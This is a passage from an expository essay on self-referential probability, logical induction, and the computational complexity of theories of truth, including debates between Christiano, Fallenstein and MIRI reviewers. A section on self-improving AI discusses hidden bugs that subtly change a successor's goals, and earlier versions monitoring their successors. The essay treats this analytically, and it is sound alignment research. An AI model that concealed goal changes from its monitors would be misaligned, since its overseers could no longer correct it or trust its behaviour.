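Demski applies the same point to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy its prior rates highest. Such an agent may still want to modify itself if it cannot foresee all its own calculations. It may not know what it will do, and so prefer to commit itself to a decent action now, or it may prefer to become an agent that thinks for longer and adopts a different policy. This is a strong objection to treating a prior as a machine's complete self-model. It does not establish which computations a machine should trust.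 The logical inductor has a definite rule for that, which is to give influence to the traders that have made money.

### What a finite machine gets

These theorems don't constrain a logical inductor's prices over any finite period. If we replaced its prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. A system could therefore satisfy the definition and be wrong about itself for as long as anyone used it.

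A designer also cannot calculate how long to wait for prices to become accurate. No program can name, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every logical inductor. Such a program would let us decide whether any given φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a price that is too low after the day named for some margin. If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds. If it is not, its price approaches something below $1, and the second search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic. The result does not rule out bounds for narrower classes of sentences, and a designer who wants an approximation with known error would have to look there.

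The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. It searches for prices by trial and error, and to enforce the budgets it considers every combination of truth values that the proved sentences allow. Thirty unrelated sentences allow more than a billion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Restricting the market to simpler traders would make it faster, but it would then miss some patterns. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need.

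Decisions raise two further problems. A system deciding whether to attempt a task needs an answer now, and nobody has found a way to direct a logical inductor's effort towards one sentence. The system may also need to know what would happen if it took an action it will not take. Before the deductive process rules the action out, the market's prices may give a sensible answer, but no theorem guarantees it. Afterwards, the action's probability tends to 0, so calculating the conditional probability again means dividing by something close to 0. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) extends the approach from beliefs to choices and uses it to justify playing Nash equilibria, but leaves open whether the theory can help build better real-world systems.

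Work since then has not produced a practical version. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) still relies on the 2016 definition, and the 2025 predictor of Meulemans and colleagues still needs an oracle. A logical inductor gives weight to methods that have predicted well, whether or not anyone can say why they work. A different approach tries to use reasons instead of a track record. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) studies programs that estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments about it, and treat two expressions as independent until an argument connects them.

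Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a more modest experiment, in which a designer would choose a narrow subject and a fixed collection of very fast traders, then use a standard training method such as gradient descent to find prices at which the traders' orders nearly balance. The theorems would no longer apply, so the designer would have to test whether the prices came to respect logical patterns, including patterns in the system's own behaviour.

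## The case that practical AI systems need no such semantics

Some AI researchers think designers need no special theory of self-referential probability. They expect a system that estimates ordinary quantities well to estimate quantities about itself well too. Paul Christiano makes the fullest argument for this view. He is also the first author of the paper proving that a coherent reasoner can know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small.

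Christiano makes the argument in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital. The essay is about a related problem that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Fallenstein and Garrabrant worked, was studying at the time. Suppose an AI system may rewrite its own code, but only after proving that the new version is safe. If the new version will also act only on what it can prove, the old version must prove that whatever the new one proves is true. But mathematical systems can only prove the soundness of weaker systems, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains, so each version would have to trust less mathematics than the one before.

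### Self-trust as ordinary evidence

Christiano imagines an agent, A, that shares our values and estimates every quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do. A is considering whether to create another agent, B, which might be a new design or a later version of A. His argument has five steps:

1. How good it would be for B to exist is one more quantity to estimate.
2. A's estimates are as good as ours, so A will not predictably set this one too high or too low.
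3. A needs no axiom that its own judgements are true. It can treat them like the views of a wise peer, which are evidence, and perhaps strong evidence, but which new evidence can override.
4. A will therefore handle decisions about itself and its successors correctly, as a special case of reasoning under logical uncertainty.
5. So researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and if they don't, they can probably leave it to a human-level AI.

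Only the third step bears on π. The theorems about self-trust refute principles that allow no exceptions, such as van Fraassen's, but Christiano's agent accepts no such principle. Christiano thinks people trust themselves, to the extent they do, because they have seen how often they turn out to be right, and the theorems do not rule out that kind of trust.

Christiano does not discuss the logicians' semantics. Someone who wants to use his argument against them could be making any of three claims:

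- The paradoxes do not arise in practice.
- They arise but do no harm.
- They do harm, but formal semantics does not help.

Any one of these would be reason enough for a designer to ignore the semantics, but each needs its own evidence. For example, people cope with questions about themselves, which is some evidence that the paradoxes are harmless, but it is not evidence about whether a theory would help a machine that copes badly.

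### Whether the paradoxes arise

In 2016, while deciding whether to fund MIRI, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers to assess MIRI's recent work. It published some of the results as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Christiano was one of the advisers, so the reviews are not fully independent of his essay. None of the three papers is about probabilistic liars. The closest is by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who programmed a proof system to reason about its own proofs, with self-updating software in mind. Their approach requires one more assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets for each further generation of updates.

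One adviser who reviewed this paper agreed with Christiano. They thought the difficulties were probably "non-issues for probabilistic reasoners" that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. The adviser added that anyone who considered the question closed had probably not engaged seriously with the other side. A second adviser doubted that the problem would come up, because they expected AI agents to reason heuristically, using logic when it helps but not working mainly by proving theorems.

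Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He agreed that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and said MIRI used it because it was the main tool mathematics had for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". But he denied that heuristic systems are exempt, because diagonalisation, the kind of construction that produces π, is not limited to logic.

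The contrary program from the theory of reflective oracles shows that he is right about this. A version of it, D, can contradict any forecasting system that answers with a fixed probability, whether the system works by proof, by statistics or with a neural network. If the system gives a probability of 0.3 that D will output 1, D outputs 1 and the forecast is wrong by 0.7. If it gives 0.8, D outputs 0 and the forecast is wrong by 0.8. The best possible forecast is 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2.

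D shows that such cases are possible, but they may still be rare. No program can answer every question about what programs do, yet engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs, partly because they can choose to write ones that are easy to analyse. Christiano argues that software bugs in improbable corner cases do most damage when an adversary is searching for them, and he thinks the design of an AI system generally involves no adversary.

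This is less reassuring once the system is in use. A trader who profits when a published forecast is wrong has a reason to look for cases like D, and agents that predict each other can create the same circularity without malice. The sentence π itself may never come up, but its pattern can. How often it does depends on who can read the system's estimates and act on them, even if we call the system heuristic.

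### Whether they do harm

Christiano considers the sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". He says that if he learned that he assigned X a probability of 49%, he would change his mind and start believing X. He compares this with learning "I assign Y a probability of 49%; also Y", after which he would start believing Y. His confidence in Y only summarized his earlier evidence, and now he has better evidence. With X, the better evidence is the fact that he assigned it 49%.

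This does not yet resolve the paradox. Suppose the agent's probability for X rises from 49% to 99%. X is now false, and if the agent learns its new probability, by the same reasoning it should disbelieve X. These are the first two steps of the endless revision sequence over worlds, and Christiano describes only the first.

An agent's belief about a self-referential sentence can settle after one revision if the sentence refers to a specific time. Let X be "at noon I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". The agent assigns X 49% at noon, discovers this a minute later, and becomes nearly certain of X. The new belief is stable because nothing the agent believes at 12:01 can change what it believed at noon. On this reading, Christiano is right that the paradox does no harm to beliefs about the past, but his answer leaves open what the agent should have believed at noon. Logical induction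 provides an answer, since the probability a logical inductor assigns to such sentences approaches 50%.

A machine might manage without that theory. Suppose that each time an agent checks the undated X, it moves only a tenth of the way towards the answer its latest probability implies. From 49% it rises to 54.1%, falls to 48.7%, rises to 53.8%, and eventually alternates between about 47% and 53%. This rule keeps the agent close to 1/2, although nothing in its program represents the paradox.

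That is good evidence for the claim of harmlessness, as long as nothing important depends on which side of 1/2 the agent is on. Alice's promotion does depend on that. So would a rule that let a system act without supervision whenever its confidence in success was at least 50%. Under such a rule, this agent would alternately gain and lose permission from one update to the next.

### Whether a theory would help

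The reviewers were most critical of MIRI's work when they considered its use in real systems. A second paper, *Inductive Coherence*, described a program that repeatedly guesses the probability of each mathematical statement, with the guesses converging to coherent values. An outside reviewer asked how someone who had to make a quick decision could be confident that an early guess was any good. The reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could compute how close a guess was to its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues soon proved something similar about logical inductors.

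An adviser objected that a system could satisfy the paper's definition and still report certainty about something it had not proved, provided that more computing time would correct this. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably, and gave the example of Q-learning, in which a system learns by trial and error how much each action is worth. Q-learning overestimates these values because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate will be 1 three times out of four, and will average 0.5. A later method, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to estimate its value. In this example, the second estimate averages 0. Researchers thus needed no semantics for self-reference to find and reduce a systematic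 error in systems' estimates of their own prospects.

Soares thought this kind of research was worthwhile too, but expected other researchers to do it anyway. He defended MIRI's work by arguing that heuristics that approximate something unworkable probably won't work very well either. Designers who want heuristics that can reason about themselves therefore need to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable and which tend to fail.

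Logical induction, which Soares mentions in the same reply as a recent success, is a counterexample to his first point. It approximates coherence and introspection together, so an approximation can succeed even when its ideal is impossible. But logical induction also supports his second point. Its introspection theorem gives no guarantee near the ends of a range, which is where the perfect version breaks down, and someone who had never studied the paradox would not have known to leave that gap. Which faults an approximation inherits has to be settled by particular theorems.

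The claim that formal semantics does not help is most convincing when applied to the value of π, because different constructions give π different values. It is less convincing when applied to the impossibility proofs, because a designer can benefit from them without computing anything.

Soares guessed that the disagreement was less about paradoxes than about how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. One of the advisers thought designers would probably have to do without such an understanding, and expected them to train systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were.

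### Leaving the problem to a capable machine

Finally, Christiano suggests delegating the work to AI. A system with human-level reasoning would be as good as people at judging whether a new design is reliable, so he suspects we gain little by doing the work early.

Part of his reason is that he expects tens of major changes, not billions. Ten successive improvements of 30% multiply a system's efficiency by more than 13, which would make most earlier work obsolete. With fewer changes, each one requires less certainty. If every change had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the system's goals, ten changes would carry a total risk of just under 10%. With a billion changes, the chance of corruption at each one would have to be about one in a hundred billion to keep the total risk near 1%, and it is hard to see how testing alone could establish that.

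Christiano also thinks the dangerous kind of bug is rare. It would have to subtly change the program's goal while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended, and then stay hidden. Earlier versions of the system could monitor their successors, and several supervisory systems are unlikely to fail at once.

Christiano considers the objection that a flaw in the first system's standards of reasoning could become permanent. If its designers left out a pattern of reasoning that people accept, the system would treat that pattern as an error and build successors that rejected it too. He replies that an effective reasoner will adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, much as people developed logic and mathematics to fit the facts. This is plausible for most subjects, but less so for predictions that make themselves true, like the yoga student's. A reasoner whose expectation of failure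 caused it to fail would see its predictions confirmed and have no reason to change how it reasons.

Fallenstein had not considered this argument before Christiano made it, and conceded in reply that the best plan might be to build an agent as good as people at mathematical philosophy and have it improve itself a few dozen times. The much more capable agent that resulted could then work out a way of making decisions that was reliable enough for unlimited self-improvement. But Fallenstein doubted that we could build the first agent and have good reason to trust it. We would need to be confident that it was pursuing the goals we gave it, and that its reasoning would stay reliable on new, untested kinds of problem.

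Formal proof can give us that confidence in many fields, but not in mathematical philosophy. Fallenstein thinks testing can't provide it either, because nobody can watch a hundred systems improve themselves without limit and see how many turn out well. An agent could prove fifty interesting theorems and still fail when it first had to reason about itself as part of the world. People's ability to do this is poor evidence that other intelligent systems could, because natural selection favoured creatures that cope in unfamiliar surroundings, and other systems may lack that robustness.

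Christiano responded that these would be failures to predict the world well, including the AI systems in it. He thought ordinary techniques could prevent them and saw no special role for formal proof.

Fallenstein objects to the second step of Christiano's argument, which assumes that A estimates every quantity as well as we do. If a system can be excellent at most estimates but poor at those about itself, then success on ordinary tasks does not justify the conclusion. Experiments on trained systems can test whether systems that are good at other estimates are also good at estimates about themselves.

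### How opinions moved

Fallenstein kept working with formal proofs but planned to spend more time on other ways to model self-improvement. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year. The foundation's advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning underlies the most capable AI systems, so that condition looks likely to be met. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work, despite his essay.

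A year later the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. The foundation now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", although its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. Logical induction is a computable learner, so the larger grant offers little support for the logicians' semantics.

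Christiano later returned to the assumption in his second step. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, he and four colleagues try to state exactly what it means for an estimator to be unable to predict its own errors. In their example, an estimator has to guess the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Knowing nothing else, it should guess 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in all. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 should raise the guess to 90.5. But before the estimator has seen the proof, its best estimate of what it will guess afterwards should still be 90, because if it expected to guess 90.5, it should guess that already.

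Christiano and his colleagues found this requirement hard to use, mainly because it concerns the estimator's estimates of its own output. An estimator might pass just by recognising any question about its own later guess and repeating its current one, even if its other estimates were poor. The requirement also puts few constraints on what the estimator should do with simple inputs, since even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

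Christiano and his colleagues therefore tried a substitute that avoids self-estimates and required only that an estimator's errors average out over a known range of problems. In one of their two test cases, they proved that a natural version of this requirement takes an infeasible amount of computation to meet. In the other, an estimator that met the requirement sometimes gave negative answers for quantities that had to be positive. They concluded that the substitute was unlikely to succeed, and left open whether any exact version of the principle matches our intuitions about good estimation. Because they could not define the self-estimates precisely, their results make it harder to treat self-estimation as just another case of estimation, though they don't show that a capable system would estimate itself badly.

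## Whether a non-computable construction can guide a computable system

Engineers often work towards ideals that no machine can reach exactly. For example, no program can write out pi in full, but a program can calculate it to within a millionth, and its designer knows how close that is to the target. Soares doubted that heuristics modelled on something unworkable would work well. Whether his doubt applies to self-models depends on how far the ideal is from being computable, which logicians have measured for several of the constructions.

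### What an approximation can promise

Wyeth and colleagues separate several senses in which a program can approximate a quantity:

- An estimable quantity is one that a program can calculate to within any margin the designer names. Pi is an example.
- A lower semicomputable quantity is one that a program can approach from below, with guesses that never fall. The designer always knows that the quantity is at least as large as the latest guess, but not how much larger. The chance that a randomly generated program halts is an example, since running more programs for longer can only reveal more that halt.
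- A limit-computable quantity is one that a program's guesses approach while possibly moving both up and down. No guess gives the designer a bound in either direction.

Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computability too weak to be useful to finite reasoners. They compare it with large-sample statistics, which also relies on what happens in the limit. Statisticians can defend that reliance because they often know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, but limit-computability alone guarantees no such rate.

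Coherent probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic can be limit-computable. Mercier and colleagues go through all the sentences in a fixed order and accept each one unless it contradicts the theorems of arithmetic together with the sentences already accepted, in which case they accept its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. A program can't directly rule out a contradiction, but it can accept a sentence provisionally and reverse the decision if it later finds one. The decision on each sentence changes only finitely many times, because only finitely many sentences come before it, but the program can't determine when the last change has happened. Averaging the probabilities from several lists that start from different empirical facts gives values between 0 and 1.

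No such probabilities are estimable. If they were, a program could go through the sentences and choose each one or its negation, keeping the joint probability of its choices above 0. At least one of the two options always has positive probability, and a close enough estimate would confirm it. The program would therefore compute a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

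Probabilities that also satisfy Gaifman's condition cannot be computed even in the limit. The condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number from 0 to n has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent probabilities meeting this condition give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Every limit-computable function can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, but by Tarski's theorem no such formula defines the set of true sentences.

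Gaifman's condition is a form of countable additivity, which the reasoner of Christiano and colleagues lacks. Logical inductors lack it too, since the probability they assign to the consistency of arithmetic stays below 1 even in the limit. This apparent defect is unavoidable for a computable inductor, because no program could approach the limiting prices of an inductor that satisfied the condition.

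### Kripke's least fixed point

Kripke's least fixed point for truth is much harder to compute. *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth* (Speranski 2017) surveys the results, starting with John Burgess's 1986 proof that the fixed point is Π¹₁-complete. A Π¹₁ question is whether every set of numbers meets a given condition stated in the language of arithmetic. Membership in the least fixed point is such a question because a sentence is in it exactly if it belongs to every set of sentences closed under Kripke's rules. "Complete" means that a program can translate any other Π¹₁ question into the question of whether some sentence is in the fixed point. One such Π¹₁ question is whether a tree described by a program has no infinite path.

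The number of rounds gives a sense of the difficulty. "0 = 0" is settled in one round, "it is true that 0 = 0" in the next, and so on. A sentence saying that everything in this series is true is settled only after all the finite rounds, and further series can be built from that sentence. Speranski shows that the process stops only after passing through every infinite stage that a program can describe.

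Stopping the construction early is of limited help. Under the strong Kleene rules, each stage that a program can describe is simpler than the fixed point, but even the first round settles every true sentence of arithmetic, so it is already beyond limit-computation. For Kripke's supervaluational versions, every stage after the start is as hard as a Π¹₁-complete set.

Nobody seems to have published a classification of the probabilistic versions, but a lower bound follows from a theorem in Campbell-Moore's thesis. If every world has the same ordinary facts, her least fixed point gives a sentence probability 1 if Kripke's construction settles it as true, 0 if the construction settles it as false, and the interval from 0 to 1 if the construction leaves it open. A general method for computing her fixed points would therefore also compute Kripke's.

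A designer who describes the fixed point with axioms instead of computing it cannot describe it completely. Speranski notes that no list of axioms that a program can generate is true only of Kripke's least fixed point. *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) finds the same difficulty in a theory with a better treatment of "if". It also points to a less complex variant that axioms can describe completely, so some of the difficulty comes from the choice of construction.

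### What the ω-rule costs

Campbell-Moore's axioms prove everything that holds in all her Kripke-style models only when combined with the ω-rule. This rule needs infinitely many premises, one for each natural number, so proofs that use it can be infinitely long.

The ω-rule is powerful even without probability. Take a program that never halts. For each number n, arithmetic proves that the program has not halted after n steps. The ω-rule then allows the conclusion that it never halts. A machine that could apply the rule could therefore solve the halting problem, and by similar steps it could prove every truth of arithmetic.

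Without the rule, a program can list everything provable from the axioms. It will miss some statements that are true in all the models, but everything it derives is true in all of them. For example, if the program proves that φ has probability at least 0.3 and that "not φ" has probability at least 0.4, then φ's interval lies between 0.3 and 0.6. More computation can narrow these bounds but never makes them wrong, so they are more useful to a designer than convergent guesses.

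The bounds may also stay wide, and the program can't always determine why. For π they should stay at 0 and 1 forever, since π's interval is [0, 1], but for an ordinary, difficult sentence they might stay there for a million steps and then narrow. A system that acts cautiously whenever the bounds are wide does not need to distinguish these cases.

### Revision theories

Revision theories can be even harder to compute. The standard revision theories of truth, developed by Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap, count a sentence as true only if it comes out true however the revision starts. Antonelli (1994), in *The Complexity of Revision*, proved an upper bound on the complexity of two of these systems. It matches a lower bound that Philip Kremer found independently, so both systems are Π¹₂-complete. A Π¹₂ question asks whether, for every set of numbers, there is another set that stands in a given arithmetical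 relation to it. Welch (2003), in *On revision operators*, studies "fully varied" revision sequences, which must include every choice available at limit stages, and places the resulting truths one level higher.

In *Comparing inductive and circular definitions*, Kühnberger, Löwe and colleagues (2004) trace this complexity either to considering every possible starting assignment or to allowing free choices at limit stages. If the revision always starts from the same assignment and follows a simple fixed rule at limit stages, its results never reach Π¹₂-completeness. But even a single revision sequence can define sets that no construction like Kripke's can.

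A designer could simplify revision by fixing the starting values, but would lose information. A single revision sequence leaves the truth-teller with whatever value it started with, and only comparing sequences with different starting values shows that this value is arbitrary. For a short list of sentences, a program can try all the starting values.

These theories are hard to compute because they interpret a whole language at once, including all of arithmetic. The finite lists of interdependent sentences described earlier, over finitely many worlds with known facts, present no such difficulty. The following table runs from the easiest constructions to the hardest:

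| What the designer wants | Difficulty | What a program can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Values for a finite list of interdependent sentences | Computable | The values themselves |
| A logical inductor's prices on a given day | Computable | Exact prices, at unknown distances from their limits |
| Consequences of Campbell-Moore's axioms, without the ω-rule | A program can list them | Bounds that are never wrong but may stay wide |
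| A logical inductor's limiting prices, or a suitably chosen reflective oracle | Limit-computable | Guesses that converge, with unknown error |
| Coherent probabilities that meet Gaifman's condition | Not definable in arithmetic | No convergent guesses for the language as a whole |
| Kripke's least fixed point for truth | Π¹₁-complete | No convergent guesses for the language as a whole |
| Gupta and Belnap's revision theories of truth | Π¹₂-complete or harder | No convergent guesses for the language as a whole |

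The logical inductor appears twice because a machine uses its daily prices, while the theorems about coherence concern its limiting prices. The limiting prices are coherent and assign probability 1 to every theorem, so the result of Mercier and colleagues implies that no program can estimate them all with known error. Garrabrant and colleagues list computable approximation as their first requirement for reasoning about logic. They point out that this requirement rules out an earlier proposal by Hutter and others, which has no computable approximation.

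The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for finding one, and Wyeth and colleagues say it looked as if the probabilities an oracle assigns might not be definable in arithmetic. Some oracles turned out to be limit-computable, while others are far harder to compute. Even with a limit-computable oracle, two machines that stop at different guesses are no longer using the same oracle, and the theorems about mutual prediction assume that they are.

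### Predictors with a limited number of steps

The paradoxes persist even when every reasoner has a time limit and so cannot regress forever. Suppose a predictor, A, has N steps to predict whether a program will output 0 or 1, and its answer counts as 0 if it has not finished by then. The contrary program, D, can run A for N steps on the question of what D will output, then output the opposite. D always halts, after somewhat more than N steps, and A is always wrong about it.

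A second predictor with enough extra time can get D right by running it. But someone can then write another program that does the opposite of what that predictor outputs. So no single time budget is enough to predict every contrary program, although each one is predictable with a large enough budget. Computer scientists use the same argument to prove that programs with more time can solve more problems.

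The limit removes the contradiction. Consider the sentence "A does not, within N steps, give this sentence a probability of at least 1/2". Unlike π, this sentence has a definite truth value, which anyone can find by running A for N steps and checking its answer. Like the date in Christiano's sentence about noon, the time limit turns a paradox into an ordinary mistake, which A can correct only after the N steps are over.

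Having more computing power than an opponent only partly protects a predictor. If D has only N/2 steps, it usually can't run A to the end, while A can run D and predict it correctly. But D may find a shortcut if A's answers follow a simple pattern. And if A publishes its answer, D can read it and do the opposite in a few steps, without running A. Alice's boss can defeat her forecast in a similar way, just by noticing how confident she seems.

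### Löb's theorem for bounded reasoners

Helpful forms of self-reference are also possible when computation is limited. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem, the result behind the five-dollar mistake, for reasoners that can search only for proofs of limited length. In a simple case, p(k) is a statement about a program that can search only for proofs of at most k characters. Suppose a proof system proves, for every large enough k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system also proves p(k) for every large enough k.

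The bounded version works because a proof about a long search can be short. The number one million takes only seven digits to write, and a general proof for every large k needs few extra characters to apply to a particular one. The proof therefore fits within the limit once k is large.

FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two copies play each other, each searches all proofs of up to k characters. If there is a proof within that limit that FairBot cooperates with its copy, both find it and cooperate. By Critch's theorem, it follows that they do cooperate for every large enough k. Neither has to simulate the other, so they avoid an endless regress of simulations.

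The FairBot results are good evidence that a non-computable ideal can guide the design of a computable system. Researchers first assumed an unlimited search for proofs, which no program can complete, and proved that FairBots would cooperate. The bounded theorem later confirmed the prediction for real programs. By the same reasoning, a bounded money-seeking agent makes the same mistake as the unbounded one, unless it finds a different proof first.

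With a very small limit on its proof search, FairBot finds no proof that its copy will cooperate, so it defects. A designer who tested two such programs with small limits would see them defect, and could wrongly conclude that they would also defect with larger limits.

### A forecast that changes its own chances

A machine that publishes forecasts usually faces a much smaller problem than interpreting a language. It has to find a number that will still be right after people have reacted to it. Suppose that if a system announces probability p for an event, the event's chance becomes

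f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(10(p − 1/2))).

This would happen if the threshold Alice's boss used varied from day to day around 1/2 instead of staying fixed there. The higher her announced confidence, the less likely it is to fall below that day's threshold. If she announces 0.4, her chance of promotion is about 0.73, and if she announces 0.6, it is about 0.27. Because the curve falls as her announced confidence rises, it crosses the line f(p) = p only at 1/2, so 1/2 is the only forecast that is accurate once she announces it.

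An obvious way to look for it is to announce a number, calculate the resulting chance, and announce that next. Another is to move only a fifth of the way from the current number to the resulting chance. Both columns start from 0.4:

| Step | Full revision | A fifth of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.466 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.499 |

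With full revision, the value swings wider until it alternates between about 0.007 and 0.993. The curve's slope at the fixed point, 1/2, is −2.5, so each full revision near that point reverses the error's direction and makes it about 2.5 times as large. Moving a fifth of the way multiplies the error by 0.8 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.3. The system has the same information about the curve in both cases, so the failure comes entirely from the updating rule.

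The gradual method also has a known error bound, which limit-computable constructions lack. Wherever it starts, each step removes at least a fifth of the remaining error, so 18 steps bring the forecast within 0.01 of 1/2. Computing f(p) at any step also gives a bound, because the curve is falling and the fixed point therefore lies between p and f(p). After three steps, p is 0.497 and f(p) is about 0.508, so the fixed point lies between those values.

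In practice, a designer may have to estimate the curve by making announcements and recording what happens. With about 10,000 trials at one value of p, the designer could typically estimate the chance there to within half a percentage point. The bound would then also include this error.

As the curve gets steeper, the largest step that still lets the forecast settle at 1/2 shrinks towards zero. For example, if we replace the 10 in the formula with 100, the slope at 1/2 becomes −25, and each step must cover less than 1/13 of the distance, so a fifth is too much.

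If the curve is replaced with a jump, so that the event is certain when p is below 1/2 and impossible otherwise, there is no fixed point. A system that moves a fifth of the way at each step ends up alternating between 4/9 and 5/9, much like the agent that moved a tenth of the way each time it checked X. The event is certain after an announcement of 4/9 and impossible after 5/9, so although averaging makes the forecasts steadier, none of them is accurate.

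Leitgeb's revision theory in effect averages with shrinking steps. Each stage moves a sentence's share of true stages towards the latest truth value, first by 1/2 of the remaining distance, then by 1/3, then by 1/4, and so on. On the smooth curve, the same step sizes take a forecast from 0.4 to 0.566, 0.491 and 0.499. On the jump, they bring it ever closer to 1/2, as they did for π. So although the full theory continues through infinite stages, it contains a short, practical updating rule that works even if the designer doesn't know how steep the curve is.

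Randomising changes the problem itself. Suppose the jump is still at 1/2, but the system adds noise from a logistic distribution with scale 0.1 to its intended number before announcing it. The chance that the announced number falls below 1/2 is then exactly f(p), where p is now the intended number. The noise turns the jump back into the smooth curve, so an intended forecast of 1/2 is accurate again. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction similarly, by answering at random at the threshold.

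The accuracy lasts only until the announcement. Anyone who knows the rule and sees the announced 0.43 can tell that the event will happen. The noise, typically about 0.18 here, also makes the announcement less informative. Cutting the noise to a tenth of that size makes the curve ten times steeper, so the system has to revise its intended number in much smaller steps. A designer who uses randomness has to decide who may see the result and how much distortion users can tolerate.

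### The cost of finding a fixed point

With one forecast and a continuous curve, finding a fixed point takes little computation. If f(p) is above p at one end of an interval and below it at the other, a fixed point lies between them, and a program can approximate it by repeatedly halving the interval, as it does when it queries a reflective oracle.

Several forecasts that affect one another can be much harder to find. A system that announces ten probabilities, each of which influences all ten events, must search a ten-dimensional space. Testing every combination in steps of 0.01 would take about 10²⁰ calculations. Better methods exist, but in 1989 Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved that for any method that learns about a continuous rule only by testing points, the number of tests needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

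Finding a fixed point can be hard even when the rule's formula is known. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as finding approximate fixed points of continuous rules. No known algorithm is fast on every such problem. Fallenstein and colleagues construct the finite version of the reflective oracle, which handles a fixed list of queries, by finding a Nash equilibrium. This oracle is computable, but computing it may take too long for a large list.

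These are worst-case results, and a designer can often avoid the worst case by keeping the feedback weak. Suppose that changing the forecasts by at most some amount changes the resulting chances by at most half that amount. Then even full revision at least halves the largest error at every step, however many forecasts there are, so ten steps reduce it by a factor of more than a thousand. A designer who can limit how strongly people or programs react to a system's forecasts may gain more from doing so than from using a better search method.

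Checking a proposed set of forecasts is also much easier than finding one. The designer applies the rule once and sees how far each forecast moves. If none moves by more than 0.01, every forecast is within 0.01 of the chance it produces. The forecasts might still be far from any exact fixed point, and for some computable rules in two or more dimensions, no program can calculate an exact fixed point. But a forecaster only needs its forecasts to be close to the chances they produce.

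When an event responds to a jump at 1/2, even the best announcement is off by 1/2, so none passes the check. More computing power cannot help because no accurate announcement exists.

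## What to believe and bet when a belief makes itself false

No single probability that Alice gives her promotion can be accurate, because her boss's decision depends on it. One response is to look for the least inaccurate number, and another is to deny that she should have a single number. If the second response is right, the intervals and sets of values that the logicians' semantics give π are the correct answer, and a designer should not count them as a defect.

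### The most accurate credence in π

In 1998, James Joyce argued that credences, or degrees of belief, should obey the axioms of probability because incoherent credences, which violate those axioms, are needlessly inaccurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each credence and the truth value of its sentence, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. If someone gives credence 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, their score is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 whether or not it rains. Giving 0.5 to each reduces the score to 0.25 in both cases. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate by this measure, whatever the facts are.

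This comparison assumes that the facts stay the same whatever credences the reasoner has, which is false for π. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that a reasoner should instead judge credences by their accuracy in the world that would result from having them. Campbell-Moore works through his example. Let x be the reasoner's credence in π and y its credence in "not π".

- If x is below 1/2, π is true and the error is ((1 − x)² + y²)/2. This gets smaller as x rises towards 1/2 and y falls to 0. It approaches 1/8 but never reaches it, because x has to stay below 1/2.
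- If x is at least 1/2, π is false and the error is (x² + (1 − y)²)/2. This is smallest when x = 1/2 and y = 1, where it is exactly 1/8.

Caie's rule therefore requires a credence of 1/2 in π and 1 in "not π". These are incoherent because they add up to 3/2. A coherent reasoner does best by giving 1/2 to each, which has an error of 1/4, twice that of the incoherent pair. Caie concluded that rationality can require incoherence.

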